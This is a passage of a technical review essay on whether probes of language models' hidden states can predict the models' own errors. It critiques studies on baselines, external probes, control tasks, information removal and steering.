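To measure the model's confidence, Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its top candidates for the first token. On the original ParaRel questions, this average had an AUROC of only 0.69, far below the probe's. But on new topics it reached 0.73, slightly above the probe's. It also did better than the probe on Mintaka's new topics, though not on Explain's. A single number can hardly encode a question's topic, so changing the topics harms its predictions less.

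### Why the two contributions don't simply add up

Subtracting the AQE assumes that the scores for the two kinds of information, $s_Q$ for the question and $s_M$ for the model, add up to the score for both:

$$A(s_Q, s_M) \approx A(s_Q) + A(s_M)$$

AUROC scores can't literally be added this way, because a useless predictor scores 0.5, so two useless predictors would add up to 1, a perfect score. Measuring each score from 0.5 would fix that, but the sum would still be wrong, because a good predictor has less room to improve.

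A simple case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each kind of information provides one score, the two scores are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with the same spread for successes and failures. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi(z), \qquad z_{\text{both}}^2 = z_Q^2 + z_M^2$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. If the model-side score has an AUROC of 0.76 by itself, its apparent contribution depends on how good the question-side score is.

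| Question-side alone | Model-side alone | Both | Gain over question-side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The model-side information is the same in every row, but the gain ranges from 0.26 to 0.02.

Seo and colleagues infer that the probe makes more use of model-side information when shortcuts are removed, because the difference between the probe's AUROC and the AQE's usually grew. On ParaRel, it grew from 0.06 to 0.13. But under the formula above, the same AUROCs give a model-side score that falls from 0.78 to 0.69. The formula's assumptions may also be wrong, so the data don't show whether the model-side contribution rose or fell.

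The difference is easier to defend as the marginal gain from predicting errors with the hidden states instead of an sBERT embedding. That gain is entirely model-side only if sBERT extracts everything relevant from the question. A small network can detect that a question is about cinema, but probably not that the film is obscure. Any question-side information that sBERT misses counts as model-side, which overstates the model-side share.

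### A control that used only word vectors

A year earlier, Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024) had concluded in *FACTCHECKMATE* that their error predictor succeeded because of the hidden states, not the questions. The predictor is a small neural network that receives either the hidden states for the question combined into one vector or only the last of those states. They balanced successes and failures in the training data and compared their results with a guessing rate of 50 per cent.

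Alnuhait and colleagues checked whether the predictor was merely classifying questions by training it on the model's word vectors, which represent each token before the first layer processes it. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, its accuracy with Llama 2 7B was 52.3 per cent, compared with 72.9 per cent when it was trained on the hidden states. They conclude that the difficulty of the question does not contribute to the predictor's accuracy.

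The control can't support that conclusion. Word vectors contain no information about how the words relate to one another, so a question's difficulty may be impossible to extract from them even if any competent reader would notice it. If the predictor used only the last token, the control would be even weaker, because many prompts end with the same token and would produce identical input. The result shows that this network couldn't find simple word cues in one dataset. The AQE on six other datasets ranged from 0.67 to 0.83, which shows how much more a network can extract by processing the whole question.

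Alnuhait and colleagues ran the control only on MedMCQA, but their highest scores came from MMLU, a set of exam questions that they converted from multiple choice to open answers. With Llama 2 7B, the predictor was 91.9 per cent accurate on MMLU. The grading may partly explain this. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so a model would almost always fail a question whose reference answer was a full sentence. The wording of a question often shows whether it calls for such an answer.

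They also removed the states of the question's last one, two or three tokens, which is a step towards measuring errors during reading. For Llama 2 7B on questions from Google users, accuracy fell from 71.8 to 65.7 per cent without the last three tokens. For one version of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, it stayed at 78.4 per cent. Some of the predictive information is therefore available before the question ends. But as with Ashok and May's results, a text predictor given the same words might have done just as well.

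### Another language model as the baseline

Another language model of similar size is a much stronger baseline than word vectors or sBERT. Its states can capture a question's topic, format and difficulty, and probably whether a film is obscure, but its weights differ from the first model's. If a predictor based on the second model forecasts the first model's errors as well as one based on the first model's own states, those states give no advantage.

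Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this without probes in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They fine-tuned whole language models to predict, with "yes" or "no", whether a named model would answer a question correctly, and used the probability of "yes" as the forecast. They used close to 10,000 MMLU questions for training and 3,500 for testing. In the version relevant here, the predictor received only the question.

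| Model whose success is predicted | AUROC with Qwen2.5 72B as predictor | AUROC with Llama 3 70B as predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.753 | 0.747 |

Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did, so its lead in predicting itself could come from self-knowledge or from being better at predicting success in general. The results for smaller models were just as ambiguous. Llama 3.1 8B predicted itself better than Qwen2.5 7B predicted it (0.728 to 0.703), but it also predicted Qwen2.5 7B slightly better than Qwen2.5 7B predicted itself (0.737 to 0.730).

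Xiao and colleagues emphasise accuracy instead, which was 77.6 per cent when Llama 3 70B predicted its own performance and 78.2 per cent when Qwen predicted Llama's. We can learn very little from these figures because Llama answered 78.3 per cent of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate.

Fine-tuning also changes the network, so the Llama that makes the forecast is not quite the same as the one that answered the questions. A probe avoids this problem because it leaves the network unchanged.

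Xiao and colleagues then trained a *generalized correctness model* by fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on the successes and failures of eight models. They compared it with predictors that had each learned from only one model. When the predictors saw only the question, the general one was about 2 percentage points more accurate, which suggests that different models tend to fail on the same questions.

The predictor kept its advantage on a model missing from its training data. With the answers visible, it predicted the correctness of Phi-3-mini with an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini itself. Another version was given the question and the chosen option. Removing the name of the model that had answered lowered this version's AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what the predictor learned therefore applied to language models in general.

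### What agreement between models hides

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that a comparison like this can miss self-knowledge. Their *self-probe* uses a model's own hidden states to predict whether its answer is correct. Their *external probe* makes the same prediction using another model's hidden states on the same question.

Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and get the same result, right or wrong, on 80 of them.

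| | Other model right | Other model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target model right | 50 | 10 |
| Target model wrong | 10 | 30 |

An observer who has only the other model's results can predict that the target will get the same ones. These predictions will be right on the 80 agreements and wrong on the 20 disagreements, which gives an AUROC of (1 + 50/60 − 10/40)/2, or about 0.79. The observer has no information about the target model but scores about as well as many probes in this field.

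An external probe can benefit in the same way. If the other model's hidden states reflect whether that model has retrieved the right fact, they also predict the target's success on most questions. The external probe could then match the self-probe even if each model's states contain information specific to that model. A match on the full test set therefore can't show whether the states contain model-specific information.

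Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all kinds of questions but also scored them separately on the disagreements. They didn't train on disagreements alone because one model is right on those questions exactly when the other is wrong, so an external probe could learn to predict whether its own model was right and give the opposite answer.

### Facts and maths give different results

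Ashuach and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of maths problems (MATH and GSM1K, a newer set of school-level problems). The models answered the factual questions from memory. The probes were logistic regressions on the hidden state at the last token of the question, at every fifth layer. The study also used an embedding model with 8 billion parameters as another external source.

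Pairs of models agreed on an average of about 80 per cent of the factual questions and 75 per cent of the maths problems. On the full test sets, self-probes had no general advantage. On factual questions, only Gemma's self-probe beat the best external probe, by about 0.02 in AUROC. Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best external source for predicting the other two models, so its lead probably doesn't come from self-knowledge. On maths, external probes did as well as self-probes for all three models.

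On the disagreements, self-probes did better than external probes for facts but not for maths. The table shows the self-probe's AUROC minus that of the best external probe, averaged over layers. It includes Qwen3 32B, a larger model that Ashuach and colleagues added as both a target and an external source.

| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | −0.010 |
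| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.015 | −0.009 |

The self-probe had a statistically significant lead in all nine combinations of the three main models and three factual datasets when Qwen3 32B was excluded as a competitor, and in seven of the nine when it was included. Replacing logistic regression with a small neural network gave the same pattern.

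Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5 per cent. This is neither 5 percentage points of accuracy nor 0.05 of AUROC. It is the share of the distance between the external probe's AUROC and a perfect score that the self-probe closes:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{self}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{external}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{external}}}$$

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the self-probe's gain of 0.034 over the external probe is 6.8 per cent of the distance to a perfect score of 1, so the external probe must have scored about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53.

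The advantage also depends on the layer. On factual questions it is close to zero in the early layers, becomes reliably positive from around layer 10 to 15, and tends to grow after that. With the best layer instead of the average, the gains for the three main models range from 0.030 to 0.081. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the signal comes from the model retrieving facts from memory, which builds up over the layers. The growth in later layers fits this explanation, but they didn't change the hidden states to test whether retrieval causes the signal.

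On MATH, the difference stays near zero at every layer. Ashuach and colleagues' explanation is that a maths problem's structure determines its difficulty, which any capable model can detect. If so, the lead over TF-IDF that Lugoloobi and colleagues found on MATH may come mostly from question-side information, and another model's hidden states might predict the same errors just as well.

To find out which parts of a question matter, Ashuach and colleagues reduced each one to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses X, Y, and Z". They gave this text to the target model and trained new probes on its hidden states. The new probes kept 54 per cent of the original probe's lead over guessing on Mintaka, 75 per cent on TriviaQA, 74 per cent on HotpotQA and 76 per cent on MATH, but did no better than chance on GSM1K. A word such as "eigenvalue" indicates what kind of maths a problem involves,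 but a reader cannot tell from "savings account" how many steps a word problem takes.

For factual questions, this result doesn't separate the two kinds of information. A name may predict success because it is famous, which any reader could recognise, or because this particular model learned a lot about it.

### How far to trust the disagreement test

The self-probes performed poorly on the factual disagreements, with layer-averaged AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.58, calculated from the published gains. Ashuach and colleagues point out that models tend to disagree on questions where they are uncertain, which makes success harder to predict. Grading mistakes are also more common among these questions. If a grader mislabels 5 per cent of each model's answers, about 8 of the 26 apparent disagreements in the example of 100 questions will be spurious. Such mistakes could hide part of a real advantage,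 but a self-probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would still be almost useless for deciding which answers to trust.

A more serious objection is that the disagreements are not a random sample of questions. Ashuach and colleagues reply that if these questions were simply harder, self-probes and external probes should suffer equally, whereas external probes lost more. But choosing questions on which the models disagree hurts the external probe in particular. Suppose model A's hidden states contain information specific to A, while model B's contain nothing specific to B. To predict whether B will answer correctly, the external probe uses A's states, which partly predict whether A will. On these questions A succeeds exactly when B fails, so the information specific to A makes the probe's predictions about B worse. B's self-probe will therefore do better, even though B's states contain no information specific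 to B.

A positive difference therefore shows that at least one of the two models has model-side information in its states, but not which one. Self-probes outperformed external probes for all three main models, so the information is probably not limited to one model. But part of each lead may come from the external probe's disadvantage rather than from anything the self-probe adds.

The number of independent comparisons is also small. Three models form only three pairs, and the nine factual combinations reuse the same models and questions. The significance tests compare scores across ten data splits whose training sets largely overlap, which tends to make differences look more certain than they are. However, comparing each self-probe with the best of several external probes puts the self-probe at a disadvantage.

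The negative result for maths depends mainly on MATH, which has 2,500 to 3,000 disagreements for each pair of the main models, while GSM1K has only 142 to 216. On GSM1K, with the best layers, external probes beat self-probes by 0.09 to 0.145 for the three main models. The gap is hard to explain if both kinds of probe simply detect the difficulty of the problem, but it may reflect the small sample.

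Other work also finds that features of the question predict success well when the task is reasoning. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested models that had to write conclusions. Before the answer began, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success on new data better than any hidden-state probe. The study also found that careless grading can create an apparent internal signal. Grading an answer by its overlap with certain keywords makes the label depend partly on surface features, so anything that correlates with those features will seem to predict correctness.

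Comparing several answers to the same question completely removes question-side information. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* made this comparison early in the model's reasoning. At that point, the hidden states added little to a baseline that included question difficulty, but they could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question. This method doesn't work for forecasts made before the answer begins, because every attempt at a question starts from the same end-of-prompt state.

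## What a successful prediction shows about internal representations

Suppose a probe on the end-of-prompt state predicts a model's errors with an AUROC of 0.85, well above every text baseline. Concluding from this result that the model "knows" it is about to fail involves several claims of increasing strength, and each needs its own test.

| Claim about the hidden state | What a researcher has to show |
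|---|---|
| It contains information that correlates with errors | A probe predicts errors on new questions |
| It represents the network's own likely failure | The probe responds to failure itself, not just to something that often accompanies it, such as an obscure topic |
| The network uses that representation | Changing the representation changes what the network does |
| The error arises in that state | Correcting the state prevents the error, although everything before it was in order |

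A teacher may be able to predict a pupil's mistakes from shaky handwriting, even though the handwriting doesn't cause the mistakes and the pupil doesn't use it to judge the answers.

### Control tasks

A probe's success may reveal more about its own capacity to memorise than about the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this for probes that predict grammatical properties such as a word's part of speech:

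1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random label and keep it wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3.
2. Train a probe of the same design on the same hidden states to predict the random labels.
3. Subtract its accuracy from that of the probe for the real property. The difference is the probe's *selectivity*.

The random labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which label goes with which word. Suppose one probe identifies parts of speech with 97 per cent accuracy and random labels with 92 per cent. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is only 5 points, so it could have learned much of the task by itself. A simpler probe with scores of 96 and 71 per cent has a selectivity of 25 points and gives better evidence that the hidden states encode parts of speech.

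This control doesn't carry over directly to errors, because most questions occur only once. Other questions give no information about a new question's random label, so any sound probe will score at chance. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, shuffled the labels for a probe that sorts wrong medical answers into three types. Its accuracy was 51.5 per cent with the real labels and 34.6 per cent with the shuffled ones, close to the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. That rules out some faults in the procedure but doesn't measure memorisation. A closer equivalent would assign a random label to each topic, such as "wrong" for every question about Peru, and test the probe on new questions about the same topics. A high score would show that the probe can easily memorise a success rate for each topic.

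A highly selective probe may still detect only a surface feature, and its selectivity provides no evidence about whether the network uses the information.

### Misleading cues

A probe that relies on surface cues should fail when those cues are misleading. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) built a test set on this principle, though they were predicting what a request to an AI assistant requires rather than errors: whether the assistant needs outside information, whether it has to process that information, and whether the request changes something in the world, such as a booking. One misleading request mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that the assistant has to check live stock, but the request already contains the answer.

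The probes took the network's internal states at the end of the prompt as input and were trained on 1,600 ordinary requests. The table shows how often each predictor got all three requirements right. Random guessing would get all three right 12.5 per cent of the time.

| Predictor | 920 ordinary requests | 220 misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 83.3% | 38.6% |
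| Word and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

On the misleading requests, the probe's lead over word counts grows from 11 to 22 points, so the probe must be using something that word counts don't capture. But its accuracy also falls by 34 points, either because it partly relies on the same cues as word counts or because these requests are harder for other reasons.

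A similar test for errors would combine short, plainly worded questions the model gets wrong with long, technical ones it gets right. A probe that mainly detects length or vocabulary would score below 0.5. Such a test covers only the cues its designers thought of, so a probe that passes could still rely on another shortcut.

### Probes that work only on similar tasks

If a network represented its likely failure in one general form, a probe trained on one task should also work on others. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found little sign of such a general form in versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others, using the layer and token that worked best for the test dataset. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but the probes rarely beat a simple confidence measure based on the model's output scores.

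Probes transferred mainly between tasks that need similar skills. A probe trained on one set of factual questions worked on another, and the same was true of common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness and no universal one. They counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 to allow for signals that reverse between datasets, which made the scoring generous to the probes.

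Poor transfer can also result from the training data. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate correct from incorrect answers that the researchers supplied. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets and testing on one left out raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. The models may therefore contain a more general signal that training on one dataset fails to isolate. However, detecting that a supplied answer is wrong is a different task from predicting a model's own errors.

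### Errors that a model repeats

When a model answers the same question several times, it repeats some errors every time and makes others only sometimes. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 more answers to each question and called an error *self-consistent* if all of them had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They trained and tested probes on each kind of error separately, using the hidden state after the answer. They also tested *semantic entropy*, which measures only how much the meanings of the sampled answers vary. The table gives AUROCs on science questions.

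| Model | Probe, errors that vary | Probe, repeated errors | Semantic entropy, repeated errors | Probe with a second model's states, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.85 |

All four probes are worse at detecting repeated errors, which suggests that they partly detect uncertainty. Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because the probes still score 0.75 or more where semantic entropy is close to useless. Tan and colleagues didn't include a predictor based on the question's text, so the topic might account for some of the remaining signal.

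The last column gives some reason to doubt that a model's own states are special. The second model processes the question and the first model's answer, and its states improve detection in every row. In a further test on Qwen2.5 7B's repeated errors, with a 72-billion-parameter model as the second model, the best mixture gave no weight to Qwen2.5 7B's own states.

Orgad and colleagues found a similar weakness when they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. Their probes had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions that produced more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

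Repeated errors also make up a larger share of errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer errors that vary, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

### Recall instead of truth

A model may associate Barack Obama with Chicago so strongly that it names Chicago as his birthplace. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that such an error involves the same process as correct recall. They argue that probes detect whether the model is drawing on stored associations, not whether the result is true.

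To test this, they gave two models 12,293 prompts about people and other subjects. They blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how much each model's predicted probabilities changed. If the change for a wrong answer was larger than the average change for correct answers, they classed the error as *associated*. Otherwise they classed it as *unassociated*, as when a model has no information about an obscure person and names a plausible city.

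They then trained separate predictors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives their AUROCs.

| Predictor | Llama 3 8B, unassociated | Llama 3 8B, associated | Mistral 7B, unassociated | Mistral 7B, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

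Popularity, measured here by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, is a surface feature that predicts unassociated errors almost as well as the probe does. These errors make up 84 per cent of Llama's errors, so a probe can score well on a natural mix of errors while missing many of those about famous subjects.

Part of this result follows from how Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors. They chose errors that resemble correct answers in one internal respect, so it is less surprising that these errors also resemble correct answers in others. The claim that probes detect recall and not truth is also slightly too strong, because an AUROC of 0.69 is well above both guessing and the popularity baseline, though too low for a reliable warning system.

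*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) supports the link with recall. The signals that separate true from false answers depend mainly on information flowing from the question to the answer when the model has the relevant knowledge, and more on patterns in the answer itself when it doesn't. A prediction made at the end of the prompt can't use those patterns, because the model hasn't written the answer yet.

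### Removing information from a state

None of these probing results shows that the network uses what the probe detects. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, and the network computes its answer from only the first. If the second is higher for questions about obscure films, which the network often gets wrong, a probe can predict errors from it. Setting the second number to zero would stop the probe from predicting errors but wouldn't change any of the network's answers.

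Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict a property from the hidden states. Its weights give a direction $\hat{d}$ of length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every state:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

3. Repeat with new classifiers until none of them does better than always choosing the commonest value.
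4. Let the network continue from the altered states and see whether its output changes.
5. Compare the change with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

For example, if $\hat{d}$ is (1,0), the state (3,4) becomes (0,4). Elazar and colleagues applied the method to grammatical properties in BERT. A probe's accuracy in decoding a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property worsened BERT's word predictions.

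The method removes only what a linear classifier can extract, so the network may still use the same information in another form. It may also remove other useful information that shares the direction, which would change the output even if the network didn't use the information being tested.

The result of removing a direction from a model's internal states can be hard to interpret, as Liu's experiment on medical questions shows. Liu studied "overthinking", in which Llama 3.1 8B gives a wrong answer to a question that it gets right in at least six out of ten attempts. Liu removed the direction given by the difference between the average states after correct answers and after these errors. Accuracy on 1,273 test questions fell by 3.6 percentage points, because the change corrected 131 answers but made 177 correct ones wrong. Removing random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average,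 with a standard deviation of 1.8 over ten runs.

Accuracy fell when the direction was removed. It should have stayed the same if the direction carried an error signal that the network does not use, and risen if the direction caused the errors. Liu suggests that the direction overlaps with others the model needs for answering, and accepts that it may itself be necessary for correct reasoning. The fall is only about two standard deviations from the random average, so it is not certain that removing the direction did any damage.

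Cho and colleagues also removed a correctness direction from five models, and the AUROC for detecting wrong answers fell to between 0.48 and 0.51. They conclude that the direction is necessary for detection. The result shows only that the probe relied on the direction, because they did not measure how removing it affected the models' answers. In the two-number example, removing the information would make a probe fail in the same way, even though the network ignores that information.

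### Pushing a state towards success

*Steering* adds a direction to the hidden state instead of removing it:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat{d}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the direction represents correctness and the network uses it, a positive $\alpha$ might produce more correct answers.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, ran a thorough test on a very small scale. They trained a transformer with 3 million parameters to combine six numbers to reach a target, writing out each step and backtracking from dead ends. Probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the model's working. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because by then anyone can check the written expression with a calculator.

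Steering did not help consistently. The table shows some of the best and worst results from steering the model's attention components on 256 test problems.

| How they chose the direction | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the probe | 3 | 7 |
| Difference between average states | 5 | 4 |
| Direct training to make correct answers more likely | 5 | 3 |

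Other positions, strengths and parts of the network gave no dependable improvement either, and steering at several points mainly spoiled more answers.

Liu's results for a full-sized model were similar. None of 29 versions of steering reliably improved accuracy. The four that used directions from the end of the prompt gave gains of 0.2 to 1.6 points, all compatible with zero. Adding the component shared by all error types, which should have pushed the states towards those of correct answers, lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, 38 to 56 per cent of the answers changed, so the interventions weren't simply too weak. Steering may still have a small benefit, since each test alone could easily miss a gain of two points.

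Two other negative results are weaker evidence. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that, in small evaluations, directions chosen in seven ways changed the outputs, but not as intended. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a probe direction for errors that spread through a model's reasoning had no more effect than random directions, but one of the main groups of examples had an error rate of 0.0 per cent, so it had no errors to correct.

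In the main positive result, Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2 7B while it answered 617 TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 0.56 without steering, 0.52 when they steered towards correctness and 0.61 when they steered away from it. Random directions changed the error rate by less than a percentage point. Across six models, the difference between the two extremes was 2.8 to 10 points.

This is good evidence that the direction affects the answers, but weaker evidence that it represents correctness. Cho and colleagues scored answers by word overlap, and Namjoo and colleagues showed that true answers in TruthfulQA contain many more negations than false ones. A direction that only made the model deny claims more often could therefore produce the same improvement.

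A good probe can also give a poor steering direction for a mathematical reason. Suppose one number in the state is $s + n$ and another is $n$, where $s$ relates to success and $n$ does not. A probe can recover $s$ exactly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Successes and failures differ on average only in the first number, but steering along the probe's weights also lowers the second, which disrupts whatever the network uses $n$ for.

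If steering a network's internal signal of likely failure doesn't improve its accuracy, the network may still use that signal. A person who expects to be wrong can say "I don't know" without being able to find the right answer, and a network might do the same. Researchers should therefore also measure whether steering changes how often the network hedges or declines to answer.

Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors. It then declined 82 per cent of new questions of that kind, but only 28 per cent of those that led to associated errors and 29.5 per cent of questions it had answered correctly. This shows that the model could learn to act on the difference between the first kind of question and the other two, but not that it did so before the fine-tuning.

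### Locating the origin of an error

An end-of-prompt state that predicts an error may only reflect an earlier problem, such as a misread word or a fact missing from training. The error may also begin later, while the network writes its answer. Every attempt at a question starts from the same end-of-prompt state, so any difference between a right and a wrong attempt must arise during writing.

Liu's overthinking errors fit that second pattern. A probe separated them from other errors with 54.4 per cent accuracy at the end of the prompt, where guessing would give 50, and with 71.6 per cent accuracy after the answer. The increase is smaller than it looks, because always choosing the more common class would have scored 66.7 per cent on the later test. With both classes weighted equally, the later accuracy is 62.3 per cent.

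Finding where an error originates requires intervening at different places in the network. Cheang and colleagues altered the subject's hidden states, the attention from the subject to the last token, and the last token's state, layer by layer. The output depended on the subject's states in early layers, on attention in middle layers and on the last token's state in upper layers. This was true for both correct answers and associated errors, so the interventions show where the network computes its answer but not where the mistake arises.

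A stronger test would be to correct one state and check whether the error disappears, as Giulianelli and colleagues did in 2018 for the grammatical number (singular or plural) of a sentence's subject. For a maths problem or a trivia question, researchers usually have a direction that correlates with success but don't know what the correct state would be.

### What each side must concede

The best evidence that hidden states represent correctness comes from comparing several answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues drew 30 answers per question from Mistral 7B and selected the one their probe rated most likely to be correct. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions on which the model showed no preference for the correct answer. Topic and difficulty can't explain this gain, because the answers being compared all respond to the same question. The small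 advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found for a model's own states on factual disagreements also supports this conclusion.

The selection behind this argument used states from within the answers, where a probe can also respond to the answer's wording, so it can't show that the model represented its failure in advance. It also can't explain why probes transfer so poorly between skills, or why they miss so many errors that involve a strong but false association.

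Most successful predictions can be explained without assuming that the model represents failure. Obscure subjects, failed retrieval and a wide spread of possible answers all tend to accompany errors, and a probe can detect each of them. This explanation fits the evidence from internal states at the end of the prompt better than a representation of failure does, particularly since attempts to steer models towards correct answers have mostly failed.

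But the sceptic has to concede that a failed retrieval is a fact about the network, which the question's text reveals only indirectly. The probes' remaining success on repeated and associated errors also needs an explanation. A forecast can be useful even if the network doesn't use the signal. Liu withheld the 40 per cent of answers that a probe rated least reliable, which raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3 per cent, in the same model that steering had failed to correct.
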